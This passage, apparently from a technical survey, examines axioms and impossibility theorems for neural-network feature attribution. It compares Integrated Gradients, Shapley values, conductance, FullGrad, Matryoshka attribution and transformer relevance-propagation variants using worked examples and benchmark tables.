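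In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the claim about symmetry. Symmetry restricts a method only when two inputs have the same value and the same baseline, so the method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. In an example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, an input that has to move a distance d has moved d·t^(d²) by time t. At (1, 1), this path is the straight line. At (1, 1/2), where f is 1/4, the path is curved and gives x1 a share of 1/6 and x2 a share of 1/12. Integrated Gradients gives x1 1/12 and x2 1/6.

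Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, under which no share may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baselines toward their actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never backtrack. Their proof turns a network into a cost function by adding a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. Such a function exists because a smooth function on a bounded range has bounded slopes. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the linear part. They left open whether the original axioms permit only averages of path methods whose paths may loop.

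The repaired family still contains both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. Further axioms have to separate them, and the main lists are these:

| Axioms | Where they apply | Method they single out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry in v | Lists of on/off outputs | Shapley value |
| Completeness, additivity, dummy, monotonicity, scale invariance, continuity at zero, equal treatment of all inputs | Costs that never fall | Shapley value |
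| A single path without backtracking, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Networks | Integrated Gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Networks | Integrated Gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Analytic functions | Integrated Gradients |

An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. For networks with kinks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add non-decreasing positivity to the last list of axioms.

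### How the axioms force one third

The last list shows most directly how axioms can determine a number. For example, we can find the shares for f = x1·x2² by comparing it with G = x2³/3. The slope of f in x1 and the slope of G in x2 are both x2², and both inputs move by 1, so symmetric monotonicity, applied in both directions, makes the share of x1 in f equal to the share of x2 in G. Since G doesn't involve x1, dummy gives x1 nothing in G, and completeness gives x2 the whole change of 1/3. So x1 must get 1/3 in f, and completeness leaves 2/3 for x2.

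The general proof repeats this step, replacing one power of one input with one power of another until it reaches a term whose shares are known. This determines the shares for every product of powers, and linearity extends the result to polynomials. For any other analytic function, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn choose polynomials whose slopes lie just below and just above the function's. Symmetric monotonicity then implies that an input's share for the function lies between its shares for those polynomials.

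The argument assumes that slopes between the baseline and the input matter, though it doesn't assume a path. The Shapley value gives x1 a half in f and x2 a third in G, even though the slopes are identical. Someone who only wants to compare an input's presence with its absence has no reason to object to this difference.

### What would justify a path?

The Shapley value, which averages over orders, and Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, are the two extremes of a family of methods. In this family, each input moves in k equal steps, and the steps of all the inputs come in random order. The Shapley value is the case k = 1, where each input switches on in a single jump. Sun and Sundararajan point out that as k grows, the paths concentrate around the straight line, along which all the inputs increase together. The average share of x1 in f is (2k + 1)/(6k), which is 1/2 for one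 step, 5/12 for two and 0.35 for ten, and approaches 1/3.

The straight line makes sense when an input can be partly present, as when an investor puts in half the money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. A word is either in a prompt or not, and half of a word's vector usually corresponds to no text. It's unclear why a language model's slope at such a point should affect an explanation of how it handled a real prompt. Ancona and colleagues raise a related doubt because the Aumann-Shapley theory assumes that each player contributes a negligible amount, while a single input feature may contribute a lot.

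Switching features on and off also creates unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider data in which two features are always equal. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur in such data, but the Shapley value depends on the output at both. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) happens to avoid the problem here because the two features stay equal along it.

The straight line also depends on how someone encodes the inputs. If a programmer stores the second input as u = x2², f becomes x1·u, and Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2). Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because squaring isn't an affine change. Sun and Sundararajan note that the Shapley value doesn't change under any recoding that preserves order. That helps when the scale is arbitrary, as with the curve on which an image file stores brightness, but it's a drawback when the scale carries meaning. The Shapley value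 splits a product equally between two inputs even when one appears in it a hundred times and the other once, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive.

In practice, the choice between the two methods often depends on how much computation they need. Ancona and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for a model with 18 inputs, which took 262,144 evaluations of the network per prediction, and each additional input doubles that number. Integrated Gradients typically needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. Sampling random orders of the inputs makes Shapley values feasible for models with more inputs, but it only estimates them.

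### Choosing axioms, or choosing a use

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They sort attribution methods by five choices:

- the value function, which defines what the output is when a feature is absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the perturbation distribution, which defines which altered inputs count as nearby
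- the conservation rule, which defines what quantity a backward pass preserves

Changing one of these is enough to change the answer, as a new baseline did for x1·x2·x3. Neither answer is wrong in that case, because each concerns a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report all these choices along with the attribution. They also cite an impossibility theorem as evidence that no method can have every desirable property.

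Their claim that every characterization of Integrated Gradients fixes the path in advance is too strong. It is true of the axiom list that begins with a single path, but in the lists with proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, the straight-line path follows from the axioms.

The intended use of an explanation can support some axioms, so choosing them need not be only a matter of preference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest reading the less common axioms as descriptions of the contexts in which Integrated Gradients is preferable, and they expect other contexts to favour other methods. Dummy and invariance to units seem defensible for almost any use, since nobody wants an explanation to credit an irrelevant input or to change when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Completeness makes sense for dividing a bill, but less so for predicting what happens when one input is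 removed. Linearity is harder to defend this way, because it suits a system that averages the outputs of several models, but an investigator studying a single network may have no use for it. Yet every list of axioms above includes linearity or additivity, or assumes a path, which implies both.

Even with a clear purpose and an agreed method, one must still choose which variables receive credit. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who buys clicks on search pages and on other websites. The price per search click doubles from $1 to $2, with 100 clicks in both periods. The price per click on other websites doubles from 1 cent to 2 cents, while those clicks grow from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises by $299. If the variables are the total number of clicks and the average price, the average price falls, and both methods give it a share of about −$2,397. If each kind of click has its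 own price and quantity variables, the two prices together get +$150.50. Sun and Sundararajan consider the second answer more meaningful, which seems right because both prices went up, but none of the listed axioms requires that choice of variables.

### A proposal to forbid cancellation

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose a new axiom. Completeness allows a large positive share and a large negative share to cancel in the total. Their *no-cancellation completeness* requires

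Σ |A_i| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

The motivating example is a small network that sorts points into two interlocking crescents. The network's output is nearly flat except at the boundary, so points deep inside one crescent should get similar attributions. Integrated Gradients gave some of them inflated attributions of opposite sign, because the straight line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep region.

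They instead use a path that avoids steep regions. They define a path's length as the total change in output along it, counting rises and falls alike, and choose the shortest path, called a *geodesic*. They also state a theorem that a path satisfies the new axiom if and only if it is a geodesic.

A linear model contradicts the theorem. Let F = 2x1 − x2, with both inputs rising from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, but every path gives x1 a share of 2 and x2 a share of −1, so the absolute shares add up to 3. This includes the straight line, which is a geodesic here. The axiom forbids both an output that rises and later falls and inputs that push the output in opposite directions at the same moment, but the length of a path reflects only the first.

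The example also casts doubt on the axiom. Combined with completeness, the axiom forces all shares to have the same sign, even though x2 lowered the output. If one phrase in a prompt pushes a model toward refusing and another toward complying, an attribution that can't show both omits something important.

The path may still be useful without the theorem. Salek and Enguehard ranked the pixels of 100 photographs, masked the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Their method scored 0.27 on a summary of these drops, against 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. However, their method took about 14 minutes per image instead of one second, and its paths only approximated geodesics. It also seems to help with dark objects. With a black baseline image, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a share of zero, so it gave the black jets in one photograph almost no credit.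 A path on which a black pixel brightens and then darkens again can give that pixel a nonzero share.

### Explaining the function or the mechanism

Both methods satisfy implementation invariance. Ancona and colleagues defend this axiom by arguing that an explanation should depend only on the input and the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without it, attributions may carry information about the architecture. But someone who wants to monitor or edit internal components needs that information.

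Suppose one network computes x1·x2² by storing x2² in an internal unit and multiplying it by x1, and another stores x1·x2 and multiplies it by x2. Integrated Gradients attributes 1/3 of the output to x1 and 2/3 to x2 in both networks. No attribution to the inputs can show which internal unit a network has.

Path methods extend to internal units. If h(t) is the list of a layer's values when the input is at point t of the straight line, and G is the rest of the network, then unit j receives

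C_j = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j (h(t)) · h_j′(t) dt.

This quantity is called *conductance*. Its sum over the units of a layer equals the full change in output if the layer carries every input to the rest of the network. In the first network, the unit for x2² gets 2/3 and x1 gets 1/3. In the second, the unit for x1·x2 gets 2/3, and the copy of x2 that bypasses it gets 1/3.

Conductance satisfies a weaker form of implementation invariance. Once an investigator has chosen the units, conductance depends only on the functions that connect them to the inputs and the output, not on how the network computes those functions. This seems a better requirement for work on internal mechanisms, because it excludes the effects of incidental coding details while still showing what the chosen units contribute.

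Attributions to units also depend on the choice of path. In the first network, a straight line from the layer's starting values to its final values gives x1 and the unit for x2² half each, instead of 1/3 and 2/3. Conductance follows values that the network produces along the way, while the straight line may pass through combinations that no input produces.

Lundstrom and colleagues note that a layer's activations may reverse direction even when each input moves in only one direction. Suppose the output is h1·h2, and h2 rises from 0 to 1 while h1 follows 4t(1 − t), rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Both h1 and the output are 0 at the baseline and at the actual input, yet conductance gives h1 a share of −2/3 and h2 a share of 2/3. The negative share violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that repaired the uniqueness theorem for inputs, because raising either unit never lowers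 the product. The axiom therefore rules out conductance as a method for units.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier, ResNet-152, by zeroing units in order of their average conductance score. In an early convolutional layer, zeroing the highest-scoring units first destroyed accuracy quickly, and zeroing the lowest-scoring units first preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

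They also ranked units by how much they contributed to the credit for a box around the right-hand of two traffic lights in a picture. After they removed the top 1% of these units, the credit assigned by Integrated Gradients shifted to the left-hand light, and the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by conductance for the whole image instead lowered the confidence to 0.939. In this one picture, the classifier's answer did not depend on the units behind the credit for the right-hand light.

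## Theorems on what complete attributions cannot do

Most neural networks add learned constants, called *biases*, to the values they compute. A complete attribution to the inputs has to account for these constants, although no input supplied them. For example, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. The slope there is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 3, and the bias of −1 accounts for the difference.

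We could list the constant as a separate entry, so that x gets 3 and the constant gets −1, or fold it into the share of x, which leaves x with 2. Every complete method with a baseline of zero folds it in, because f(0) = 0 and x is the only input. With one unit, the choice is only a matter of presentation. But a large network has thousands of constants, and each one contributes only when the input switches its unit on. In our one-unit example, the constant contributes nothing at x = 0.5, where the output is 0.

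### Why scores for inputs can't carry the constant

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that this problem affects any method that scores only the inputs. Their theorem covers piecewise-linear functions, which include every network built from units like the one above (ReLUs). The inputs of such a network fall into regions. Within region i the output is a fixed linear function, w_i·x + b_i, where w_i lists the slopes and b_i collects the effects of the constants. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two conditions:

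- *Weak dependence on inputs.* The scores are the same for every input in a region, and depend only on w_i and b_i.
- *Completeness*, in a broader sense than the usual one. Anyone who knows the scores and the input can work out the output by some fixed rule, which need not be addition. If there is a baseline, the rule may also use the baseline and its scores, and it has to give the difference between the two outputs.

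The theorem is that no method satisfies both properties for piecewise-linear functions in general. This would be obvious under the usual definition of completeness, which requires the shares to add up to the output. In the example, the output is 2 at x = 3 and 4 at x = 5, so the shares can't be the same at both points. It is less obvious under the broader definition, which allows a method to report only the slopes and let the reader multiply them by the inputs.

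The proof is by counting parameters. With D inputs, a linear function has D slopes and one constant, but the method reports only D scores. So some pair of different linear functions must receive the same scores. A fixed rule would then give both functions the same output at every point of the region, which is impossible because they differ. For instance, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2) both have a slope of 1 at x = 3, but their outputs are 2 and 1.

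The count alone isn't enough, because one can encode D + 1 real numbers in D without losing information, for example by interleaving their digits. The proof needs a further condition, such as the scores varying continuously with the parameters. This gap makes little practical difference, since nobody would want an attribution that interleaved digits.

Srinivas and Fleuret show the conflict in a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, three points in the upper region get these scores:

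| Input | Slopes | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (4.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (12, 4) | (10, 6) |

They find it counterintuitive that Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first at one point and x1 first at another, although the output is more sensitive to x1 at all three points. In every row, the last two columns differ by −2 for x1 and +2 for x2. A network can compute the function in both regions as x1 + 2·max(0, x1 − 1) + 3x2 − 2·max(0, x2 − 1). When both inputs are above 1, the unit for x1 adds a constant of −2 and the unit for x2 adds a constant of +2. These constants cancel in the output, but Integrated Gradients assigns each one to the input that feeds its unit.

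That seems reasonable for a question about the whole change from zero, since x2 has added more than x1 by the time both reach 1.5. But it's a poor guide to the effect of the next small change.

### Crediting the constants, or leaving them out

The theorem permits an attribution that scores the constants too. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each constant as an extra input. Doubling all the inputs and constants of a ReLU network doubles its output, so gradient times input gives an exact sum over both:

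f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k.

For the unit at the start, the two terms are 3 and −1. Srinivas and Fleuret call the slopes and the constants' terms together the *full gradient*, which satisfies both conditions because it has an extra number for each constant.

An attribution that lists constants separately can still hide an input's effect. Suppose f(x) = a − max(0, b − x), with a = b = 1 and x = 2. The output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the full gradient credits the whole output to the constant a and nothing to x. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer crediting constants to choosing a baseline. The attribution correctly describes the computation that ran, but setting x to zero lowers the output to 0, so x has a removal effect of 1.

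They extend the method to curved functions by calling whatever the slopes don't account for an *implicit bias*. For y = x² at x = 3, the output is 9 and gradient times input is 18, so the implicit bias is −9. The total is exact by definition, so its exactness is not evidence for or against the division being a good one.

To visualize the result, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale the maps for each layer and add them up, so the attribution is no longer exact. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that this version, called FullGrad, also discards the constants of fully connected layers. FullGrad did well on photographs, where blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed the classifier's output less than doing the same with the other methods tested. But taking absolute values hurt when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting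 pixels, where the sign of a score matters. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the right processing may depend on the metric and the dataset.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the network has no constants, or when the input and the baseline lie in the same region, where the constants cancel. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trained three standard image classifiers on ImageNet without biases, which removes the constants, and found that accuracy fell only marginally. In these networks, gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and takes only one gradient computation. In the same networks with biases, the two methods gave very different attributions. Many language models also have few or no biases, but their softmax, gates and normalization aren't piecewise linear, so removing the biases isn't enough to make the two methods agree.

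### A function that always returns 5

Constant functions cause a more basic contradiction if shares must add up to the output itself rather than to its difference from a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove this with a constant function, such as one that always returns 5. No feature affects the output, so the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity, gives every feature a share of zero, and the shares add up to 0 instead of 5.

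Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by defining completeness relative to a baseline, so a constant output of 5 leaves 5 − 5 = 0 to attribute. A decomposition of a whole logit subtracts no baseline, so without a separate entry for constants it will sometimes credit an input that does nothing.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider a local version of the dummy axiom, under which an input gets zero attribution if small changes to it don't affect the output. A complete method that uses a baseline must sometimes violate this axiom. For example, let the output be 1 when x1 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, with x1 = 10 and a baseline of −10. Small changes to x1 don't affect the output, so the axiom requires an attribution of zero, but completeness requires a total of 1.

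### What a share reveals about nearby behaviour

People often use attributions to answer questions about nearby inputs, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, without further assumptions about the model, complete and linear methods can't answer such questions better than random guessing.

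Suppose f has a single input x, with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Any complete method must attribute f(1) − f(0) to x.

| Function | Direction at x = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Share of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Rising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | Falling | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 − 9x up to 0.5, then x | Rising | 5 | 1 | −4 |

The first two functions have the same share but respond in opposite ways to a small increase in x. The first and third are identical above 0.5 but have shares of opposite sign. The share depends on the function's value at the baseline, and the function can vary in any way between the baseline and the input.

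The general theorem has two hypotheses. The first is that the feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood being studied. An all-black image usually meets this baseline condition, as does a set of training examples with at least one outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for any local behaviour of interest, the functions that behave that way near the input and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, everywhere else. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

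Now suppose someone wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as rising and falling, using only the attributions. *Specificity* is the test's lowest probability of recognizing the first behaviour, over all models that have it. *Sensitivity* is its lowest probability of recognizing the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip reaches 1 without looking at the model.

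The proof generalizes the table. Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity to mean that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. If a model uses only feature j, completeness and linearity make j's share the output minus the average baseline output, and every other share zero. So one can fix any behaviour near the input, choose any share for j, and change the function elsewhere until the average baseline output gives that share. Doing this for both behaviours with the same share produces two models that no test on attributions can tell apart.

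This limit depends little on linearity, because completeness and the dummy axiom already determine the shares for a model that uses one feature. A method that satisfied those two axioms but not linearity would have the same limit.

### The tasks and the experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In *recourse*, a user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In *spurious feature identification*, a user wants to know whether the output responds at all to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the watermark.

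In a study of clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. That inference can fail even with two on/off inputs. Let f = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. When both are on, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, with both inputs off as the baseline, give each input zero, even though switching off either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

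Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether networks trained on real data behave any better, using five tabular datasets (on subjects such as wine and credit approval) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and drew 20 test examples. For each example, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded the outputs, and checked whether the attribution predicted the result.

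Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to random, including those without completeness, so the image results don't show that completeness caused the failures. The tabular results are better evidence that it did.

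Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the gradient can reliably detect whether a feature matters within a small enough neighbourhood. This is true for any one model with a well-defined slope, but their proposition uses a single neighbourhood size for all models, which requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Without that limit, a function can be flat right around the input and rise steeply before the edge of the neighbourhood, yet have the same zero gradient at the input as a function that never rises. Gradients can also be useless at every scale. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of piecewise-constant functions, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists.

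So the gradient can also fail on worst-case constructions. But for a given smooth model, it improves as the question becomes more local, while a complete method with a distant baseline does not.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For spurious features, they sample n nearby values at random and check whether any of them changes the output enough to matter. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

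1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n,

where δ is the size of the neighbourhood and ε is the smallest change of interest. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 0.4 chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect over 90% of effects. By the same calculation, twenty features would need about 200 million. Direct queries are therefore practical for testing a few specified changes, but not for searching every combination of words in a long prompt.

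### How much does a worst case matter?

The theorem requires a test to work for every model in a rich class, including models built to defeat the test. Training may never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't rule out helpful structure in trained networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau similarly read the result as showing what one can't conclude under very general assumptions.

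One reply is that failures are also common on average, even in a very simple class of functions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, the share has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. For n = 2 and a baseline that takes the values ±√0.75 with equal probability, the rate is 31%.

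But the stated condition is not enough to guarantee the result. If the baseline is the single point 0.8, the average of x² is 0.64, which is within the required range, yet the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. The bound does hold when the baseline values average zero, but this counterexample weakens the average-case argument and suggests that a baseline close to the input can avoid much of the problem.

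The experiments are a better answer to the worst-case objection because they used ordinary training, but the networks were small, and it's unclear how far the results carry over to language models. Questions about prompts also often differ from the questions in the theorem. An investigator usually wants to know what would happen without a word, not what would happen if its vector moved by 5%. If the baseline represents the word's absence and only that word changes, a complete method gives exactly the right answer. When several words change, a word's share can differ from the effect of removing it because the words interact. For example, three factors can each get a share of 8 even though removing any one of them lowers the output by 24.

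### Giving up both axioms

*Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason to design an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method of this kind, which uses training to rank a language model's components.

The training data consist of pairs of prompts with different correct answers. Each component's score s starts at zero. At every step the method picks a random budget k and gives each component a weight of σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is the number that makes the weights add up to k. A component with a weight of 1 computes as usual, one with a weight of 0 takes its value from the other prompt, and weights in between mix the two. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the budget varies, the scores must rank components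 well for both small and large sets.

Adding 10 to every score lowers c by 10 and changes nothing else, so the total of the scores has no meaning and the method isn't complete. The method isn't linear either. If there is only one component, its weight always equals the budget, so its score stays at zero. If the method were linear, every score would then have to be zero in any model whose components act separately.

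Arora and colleagues give these facts as one reason why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. They consider it more important that the method directly optimizes a task the user has specified, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. They seem right. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to a version of Integrated Gradients minus its average over all components, apart from a small error. Subtracting the average breaks completeness but leaves the ranking unchanged. With suitable budgets, anyone who had the Integrated Gradients scores could compute these scores from them, so the theorem would still limit what anyone could learn from them. Any advantage over Integrated Gradients must therefore come from further training.

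On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 for ranking the connections between components, while the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark covers twelve combinations of a task and a model, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest with values from the other prompt, and measures how strongly the model still favours the original answer, with the full model's result set to 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected parts favoured the answer far more strongly than the whole model did, presumably because the method left out parts that opposed it. This is useful for finding what pushes toward an answer, but the score is a strange measure of how faithfully a ranking describes the whole computation.

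Arora and colleagues recognize the problem and add a measure called *compactness*, which counts how often the original answer still scores highest and gives more weight to small sets. On this measure, their method beats Integrated Gradients or comes close behind it, depending on the kind of component. Favouring small budgets during training puts their method ahead but lowers its benchmark score.

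Other results also suggest that dropping the axioms isn't what helps. Two older methods that learn masks did worse on the two measures combined, even when Arora and colleagues trained them separately for many set sizes, which took about 50 times as much computation. Expected Gradients, which estimates Integrated Gradients by taking the gradient at random points along the path, produced rankings fairly similar to those from Matryoshka attribution. Most of the disagreement with weaker methods was about feed-forward layers, not attention heads.

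The method can also rank the weight changes made in fine-tuning, and Arora and colleagues used it to trace refusals to a small part of those changes. But in all of these experiments, it learned one ranking for a whole dataset. To explain a single incident, an investigator would need either enough similar prompts to train on or a version of the method that scores individual prompts, which Arora and colleagues leave to future work.

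### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a similar-sounding theorem about a different kind of disagreement. They call a ranking of features *faithful* if it follows a given model's attributions, *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might have produced, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. This sense of *complete* is unrelated to whether shares add up to the output.

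No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two features are so strongly correlated that equally good models rank them in opposite orders. Suppose one lending model relies mainly on income and another mainly on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one of them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%.

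As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the features are interchangeable. That makes sense for someone who wants to know which features matter in a population of borrowers. It can mislead someone auditing the one model a bank uses, because that model may depend heavily on income even if the averaged attributions show a tie. Their theorem would hold even if everyone agreed on a single attribution method, whereas the disagreements between exact decompositions arise within one trained network, on one input.

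## Attention weights held fixed or given credit

The two main versions of relevance propagation for transformers differ in whether they give attention weights any credit. CP-LRP, which *XAI for Transformers* introduced, holds the weights fixed and credits only the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed two years later, gives the weights half the credit and passes that half back to the queries and keys that produced them. The two methods can rank the tokens of the same prompt differently.

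### The two sets of rules

Let Z_ji be the matching score between the query at position j and the key at position i, which the softmax turns into the attention weight A_ji. As before, V_ip is a value entry, and R_jp is the credit that the output entry O_jp carries. CP-LRP gives the values

R(V_ip) = Σ_j A_ji · V_ip · R_jp / O_jp,

and gives the queries and keys nothing. It needs little code. A programmer marks the attention weights and the normalization factors as constants, then runs gradient times input.

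AttnLRP gives the values half of this amount and the weights the other half. It then passes the weights' credit through the softmax with the rule

R(Z_ji) = Z_ji · (R(A_ji) − A_ji · Σ_k R(A_jk)),

and splits each score's credit equally between the query and the key. The softmax rule is gradient times input applied to that one step, and as Arras and colleagues point out, it doesn't conserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss. When all the scores are zero, the softmax still returns equal weights, so they treat part of its output as a constant that absorbs credit, like the biases in ordinary layers. AttnLRP is therefore exact only if that constant has its own entry in the sum.

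Achtibat and colleagues also examined stricter rules that force all the credit back onto the scores. A later step divides by a score that may be close to zero. In one of their examples, the credits under these rules reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, while those of CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

### Two tokens in one head

Suppose an attention head has a query of 1 and can attend to two tokens. Token A has a key of 2 and a value of 8, and token B has a key of 3.1 and a value of 4. The matching scores are 2 and 3.1, so the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 2 + 3 = 5. CP-LRP assigns 2 of this output to A and 3 to B.

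AttnLRP first assigns a credit of 1 each to A's value and attention weight, and 1.5 each to B's. The softmax rule then gives A's score 2 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.5) = 0.75 and B's score 3.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −1.16. B's score gets negative credit because B's value of 4 is below the head's output of 5, so attending more to B would lower the output. Half of each score's credit goes to the token's key. Adding this to the credit for the token's value gives A a total of 1.38 and B a total of 0.92.

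| Measure | Token A | Token B | Query | Constant in the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2 | 3 | 0 | none |
| AttnLRP | 1.38 | 0.92 | −0.21 | 2.91 |
| AttnLRP, both keys lower by 2 | 1.00 | 1.29 | −0.21 | 2.91 |
| Effect of zeroing the value, weights kept | 2 | 3 | | |
| Effect of masking the token | 1 | −3 | | |

The last two rows both show removal effects. Zeroing a token's value while keeping the weights fixed gives exactly the CP-LRP scores. Masking a token shifts its softmax weight to the other token, so masking B raises the output from 5 to 8. AttnLRP ranks the tokens in the same order as masking, but its numbers are quite different.

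But that agreement depends on something irrelevant to the output. If both keys were lower by 2, the weights, the output and all the removal effects would stay the same, because the softmax ignores any constant added to every score. AttnLRP multiplies by the score itself, so its credits change and B moves ahead of A. (If the constant came from a learned bias in the key layer, that bias would absorb the difference. The problem arises when the tokens' own vectors share a component.)

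AttnLRP also gives little credit to a query that almost fully determines where a head attends. If the scores for two tokens are 4.6 and 0 and their values are 10 and 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.99 and the output is 9.9. The query receives a credit of only 0.11, although replacing it with zero would equalize the weights and cut the output to 5. If the first token's weight were 0.9, the query would receive 0.49. The slope of the softmax flattens as a weight approaches 1, so the more completely a sentence in the prompt controls where a head attends, the less credit AttnLRP passes back to it. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the vanishing slope but consider it harmless within attention because the values still receive their half of the credit.

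Freezing the attention weights gives a sentence in the input no credit for changing where an attention head attends. The attribution graphs on Transformer Circuits Thread share this gap. A head may also attend to a token because of its position rather than its content. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of relevance propagation for transformers overlook the encoding of position, which breaks conservation of relevance.

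### Testing both on film reviews

You et al. compared the methods on twelve-layer versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which has short texts, and IMDB, which has long ones. They masked tokens to compute leave-one-out effects on the predicted class's logit, then correlated these effects with each method's scores within each text. They note that relevance propagation would match the leave-one-out effects exactly in a purely linear network.

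They also ran *deletion tests*, which gradually remove tokens from the text in the order a method ranks them. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The difference between the average outputs in these two cases summarizes the result. (*Insertion tests* start from an empty text and add tokens back.) They deleted single tokens on SST and, to save computation, blocks of 16 on IMDB.

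| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Output, lowest-ranked removed first | Output, highest-ranked removed first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST: AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST: Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB: CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
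| IMDB: AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB: Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

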